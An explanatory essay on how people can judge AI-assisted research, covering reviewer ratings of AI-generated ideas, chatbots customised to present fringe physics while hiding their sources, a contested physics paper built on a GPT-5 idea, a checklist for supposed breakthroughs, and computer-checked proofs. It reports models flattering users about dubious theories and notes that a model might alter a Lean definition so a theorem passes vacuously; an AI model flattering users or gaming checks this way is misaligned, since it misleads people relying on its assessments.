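For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers then had people carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers rated the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

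| Rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. They also ended lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't establish that they were worse.

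Chance may explain part of the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores. The AI ideas in the second study started about half a point above the average AI idea for excitement and effectiveness, and the human ideas started slightly below the human average, so one would expect the two groups' scores to move closer together anyway. But this could explain only about a third of the difference between the two falls for excitement, and about two fifths for effectiveness.

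The reviewers' comments suggest another reason. Before the trial, they often gave an idea credit because they assumed it would work. One called an AI idea a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the trial, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high costs.

Reviewers also gave credit for work that was only proposed. An AI proposal called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a study with native speakers of different languages, which one reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The person who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ones lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Leaving them out didn't change the result, but they show how a proposal can gain from ambitious plans that its writer doesn't have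 to carry out.

For most qualities, ratings of the written ideas were only weakly related to ratings of the finished work. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting on paper tended to seem less exciting after they were carried out. However, the model is old, and all the ideas were about prompting. The reviewers who rated the finished work were also still judging a text, though one that included results.

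### Fluent answers from fringe papers

Experts can at least recognise claims that contradict established findings in their field. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues had two physicists mark answers from chatbots that relied on fringe science.

The researchers made two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a repository for alternative views. They instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest of the work took a few more hours.

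The physicists gave ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 between 6 and 10 out of 10 for its answers. The fringe versions got mostly zeros on the fine structure constant and no more than 2 on gravitational waves. When asked whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves, for example, the fringe version said yes, but described them as waves in a field or the vacuum rather than ripples in spacetime.

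These scores show that a chatbot can present fringe science fluently when instructed to, but not that people commonly come across such chatbots. The researchers say there is no reason to suppose anyone would at present. The two physicists were co-authors who had chosen the fringe papers, so they could probably tell which version had written each answer.

Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that lay users would notice the difference, but they didn't test any lay users. They base this inference mainly on the non-physicists on their team, who admitted they couldn't have noticed it without help. It is plausible, since readers in other experiments were poor at recognising wrong answers. But a curious reader might search the web for the claim that the fine structure constant comes from the packing of spheres, and find that physicists don't accept it.

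The researchers also ran a looser test on several unmodified models. They asked for a paper announcing that LIGO had observed a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but the responses from only one or two models mentioned this, and none mentioned that LIGO couldn't have detected a black hole that heavy. The request presented the discovery as a fact, which may have made objections less likely.

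### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

A mistake is harder to find when the theory is new and an expert presents it. In 2025, Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* in the journal Physics Letters B. He wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea had come from GPT-5. The paper's acknowledgements describe a smaller role for the models, primarily checking results, formatting the text and exploring related work.

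In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that determines how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's current state. Physicists have long wondered whether they could add such a dependence, which would make the theory nonlinear, without contradicting relativity. Relativity allows many equally good ways to divide spacetime into successive moments, and a theory should give the same predictions for all of them.

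GPT-5 suggested turning this requirement into a test. Take two places, x and y, too far apart for light to pass between them in time, and move the state forward slightly at each. The order shouldn't matter:

U_x U_y |Ψ⟩ = U_y U_x |Ψ⟩

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, and U_x and U_y are the small steps at x and y. Hsu worked out what this requires of a nonlinear theory and concluded that such theories generally fail.

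Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied that the test detects the wrong property. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he shows that the result depends on whether a theory is local, meaning that the law at each place uses only conditions at that place:

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

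The important case is a local nonlinear theory, such as the one Steven Weinberg proposed in the 1980s. About 35 years ago, Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that Weinberg's theory would allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of particles with opposite spins, and neither spin is settled until someone measures it. In a theory like Weinberg's, the law for Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which starts at zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, the average for Bob's immediately becomes −1, which changes the law for his particle however far away he is. GPT-5's test can't detect this because it leaves out measurements on such linked particles.

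Hsu acknowledges that Weinberg's theory passes the test at first, but argues that it must fail later because nonlinear change would break a condition the test relies on. Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, rejected that step in a comment published in February 2026, which included a proof that the condition survives. He developed the argument further in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (September 2026). He doesn't agree with Oppenheim on everything, since he thinks a local nonlinear theory can satisfy relativity's symmetry and still allow faster-than-light signals. In November 2026, Fedida and Kent described Hsu's argument as "rebutted" in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*. Kent had discussed the matter with Oppenheim, so their verdict isn't entirely independent.

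Hsu doesn't appear to have published a formal reply. In a comment under Oppenheim's essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he pointed out that a newer nonlinear theory fails GPT-5's test, although its inventors believe it escapes the older objection. He suggested that the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought.

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is more sympathetic. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, he calls the result about the newer theory potentially the most important in Hsu's paper, and writes that he would be impressed if one of his students had come up with the central idea. But he points to a 1994 finding that the mathematical framework behind the test breaks down in general when there are more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that this problem concerns large changes, not the very small ones in his test.

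The flaw was hard to see, even for experts. In the first version of his essay, Oppenheim treated the paper as correct but unnecessary, and he decided that its test was the wrong one only after looking more closely. The journal's reviewers had accepted the paper. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu had also used one model to propose each step, another to check it, and two more for the final checks.

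One paper can't show how often this happens, and physicists also publish mistaken papers without AI. Oppenheim, one of the critics, also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to polish his critique and simulate reviewers for it. Hsu himself warned that non-experts who use AI in frontier research are likely to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

### A checklist for supposed breakthroughs

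Someone without Hsu's training can't easily find a physicist to look for the flaw. A LessWrong user called eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) for people in this position. It lists warning signs, such as a long conversation in which a model has confirmed the breakthrough, no previous publications in the field, and words like "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence". It then recommends three steps:

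1. Give a written summary to a leading model that hasn't seen the project, preferably from a new account and with memory off. Decide beforehand how much its answer will count.
2. Turn the theory into a specific, measurable prediction, register it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest, simplest version possible and ask other people for comments.

In the suggested prompt for the fresh model, the user doesn't reveal that they wrote the theory. They ask whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is right. They also say that some people do interesting research with models while others only believe they do, and ask which is the case here. The author warns users not to take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss it.

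Allan Brooks's experience supports the idea, since Gemini dismissed his theory once he described it neutrally. But nobody appears to have tested the checklist systematically, and readers who tried it got mixed results. One reader submitted a deliberately dubious essay claiming that aging extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the reader's own. The checklist's author planned to stop recommending Gemini because it flattered users even with this prompt.

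Subtle errors are harder to catch. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, none found the flaw until he pointed them to it. GPT-5.1 then responded that his "challenge was exactly the right one". He was right, but the model's agreement was not independent confirmation, because he had already pointed to the flaw. Newer models may be better at finding such errors.

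Suppose that 10% of the theories people submit are right, and that a fresh model approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its approval raises the chance that a theory is right only from 10% to 14%, while its rejection lowers it to under 3%. With these numbers, a rejection is much stronger evidence that a theory is wrong than an approval is that it is right.

Asking more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Approval from three models with unrelated errors would raise the chance to 27%. If all three approve exactly the same wrong theories, it stays at 14%.

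Some readers objected to the questions in the prompt. One argued that users should ask whether earlier work on the idea exists, because models call things new too readily. The same reader thought users should respond to a model's criticisms instead of deciding in advance how much to trust its verdict. The author replied that people who have been fooled can easily dismiss any answer they didn't hope for, so they need to decide how much to trust the verdict before they see it.

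### Proofs that a computer can check

Some results produced with models are now real contributions to research, so a checklist that treated them all as delusions would be badly wrong. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) collects cases in which GPT-5 contributed new steps to research in fields from mathematics to biology. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation that led to a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude's work was sloppy enough that Schwartz considered his own expertise essential for judging its accuracy.

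On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. But the next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

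They could do this so quickly because Alpöge had released the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A mathematician or a model first states the theorem in Lean, defining every term precisely, and then writes the proof. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, and how well the proof is written or explained doesn't affect the result.

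People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether it means what they think it means. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because there are no such primes. A model that has trouble proving a theorem might change a definition so that the theorem becomes true in the same empty way. Checking for this is much easier than checking the whole proof. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes only a few lines to state using standard definitions.

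Computer-checked proof also can't show that a piece of mathematics answers a question about the world. If someone translated Hsu's paper into Lean, the program should reject the step that Diósi disputes, if Diósi is right. But the check could not settle Oppenheim's main objection, that the equation tests for locality instead of nonlinearity, because the equation could follow from its assumptions either way. Most theories that people work out with chatbots, such as an account of why a team misses its deadlines, are not precise enough to translate into Lean.

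### Predictions made in advance

The second step of the checklist is better suited to theories about the world. Suppose a chatbot tells a manager that her team misses half its deadlines because one person has to approve everything. She writes down that, with a second approver, the team will miss no more than two of its next ten deadlines. If the change has no effect and the team still misses each deadline with a probability of 50%, the chance of such a good result is

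(1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 56 / 1,024, or about 5.5%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to miss none, one or two deadlines out of ten. This figure doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounded. It matters that she chose the limit beforehand, because otherwise she could later decide that four misses were an improvement too.

A correct prediction still doesn't prove the theory. The second approver might have helped by catching mistakes earlier, or the next ten projects might have been easier. The checklist includes looking for predictions that other theories don't make. If the manager also predicts that projects will spend less time waiting for approval but just as long in every other stage, she can tell whether approval was the bottleneck or the projects were easier.

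Someone also has to judge whether the prediction follows from the theory. A chatbot's explanation based on "temporal misalignment" could be used to predict that a second approver will help, but it could just as easily be used to predict the opposite. A good result would then support adding approvers without supporting the theory. To check whether the prediction follows, readers have to work through the reasoning, so they again face the problem of judging a text.

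Charlie Steiner, one of the first to comment on the checklist, objected that besides making new predictions, scientists build instruments, look for patterns in data and find simpler explanations of known results. He worried that such strict requirements would seem designed to exclude the people they were meant to help. The author agreed with much of this but kept the requirements, because people with an untestable theory might otherwise conclude that theirs was an exception.

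Neither method shows whether a result is worth having. Another commenter gave the example of a theory that there are 20 people in a particular classroom. It may be new, and anyone can test it by counting, but no scientist needs it. That theory is easy to recognise as trivial, but a reader who isn't a physicist still depends on physicists to judge whether an unfamiliar equation in quantum field theory matters.
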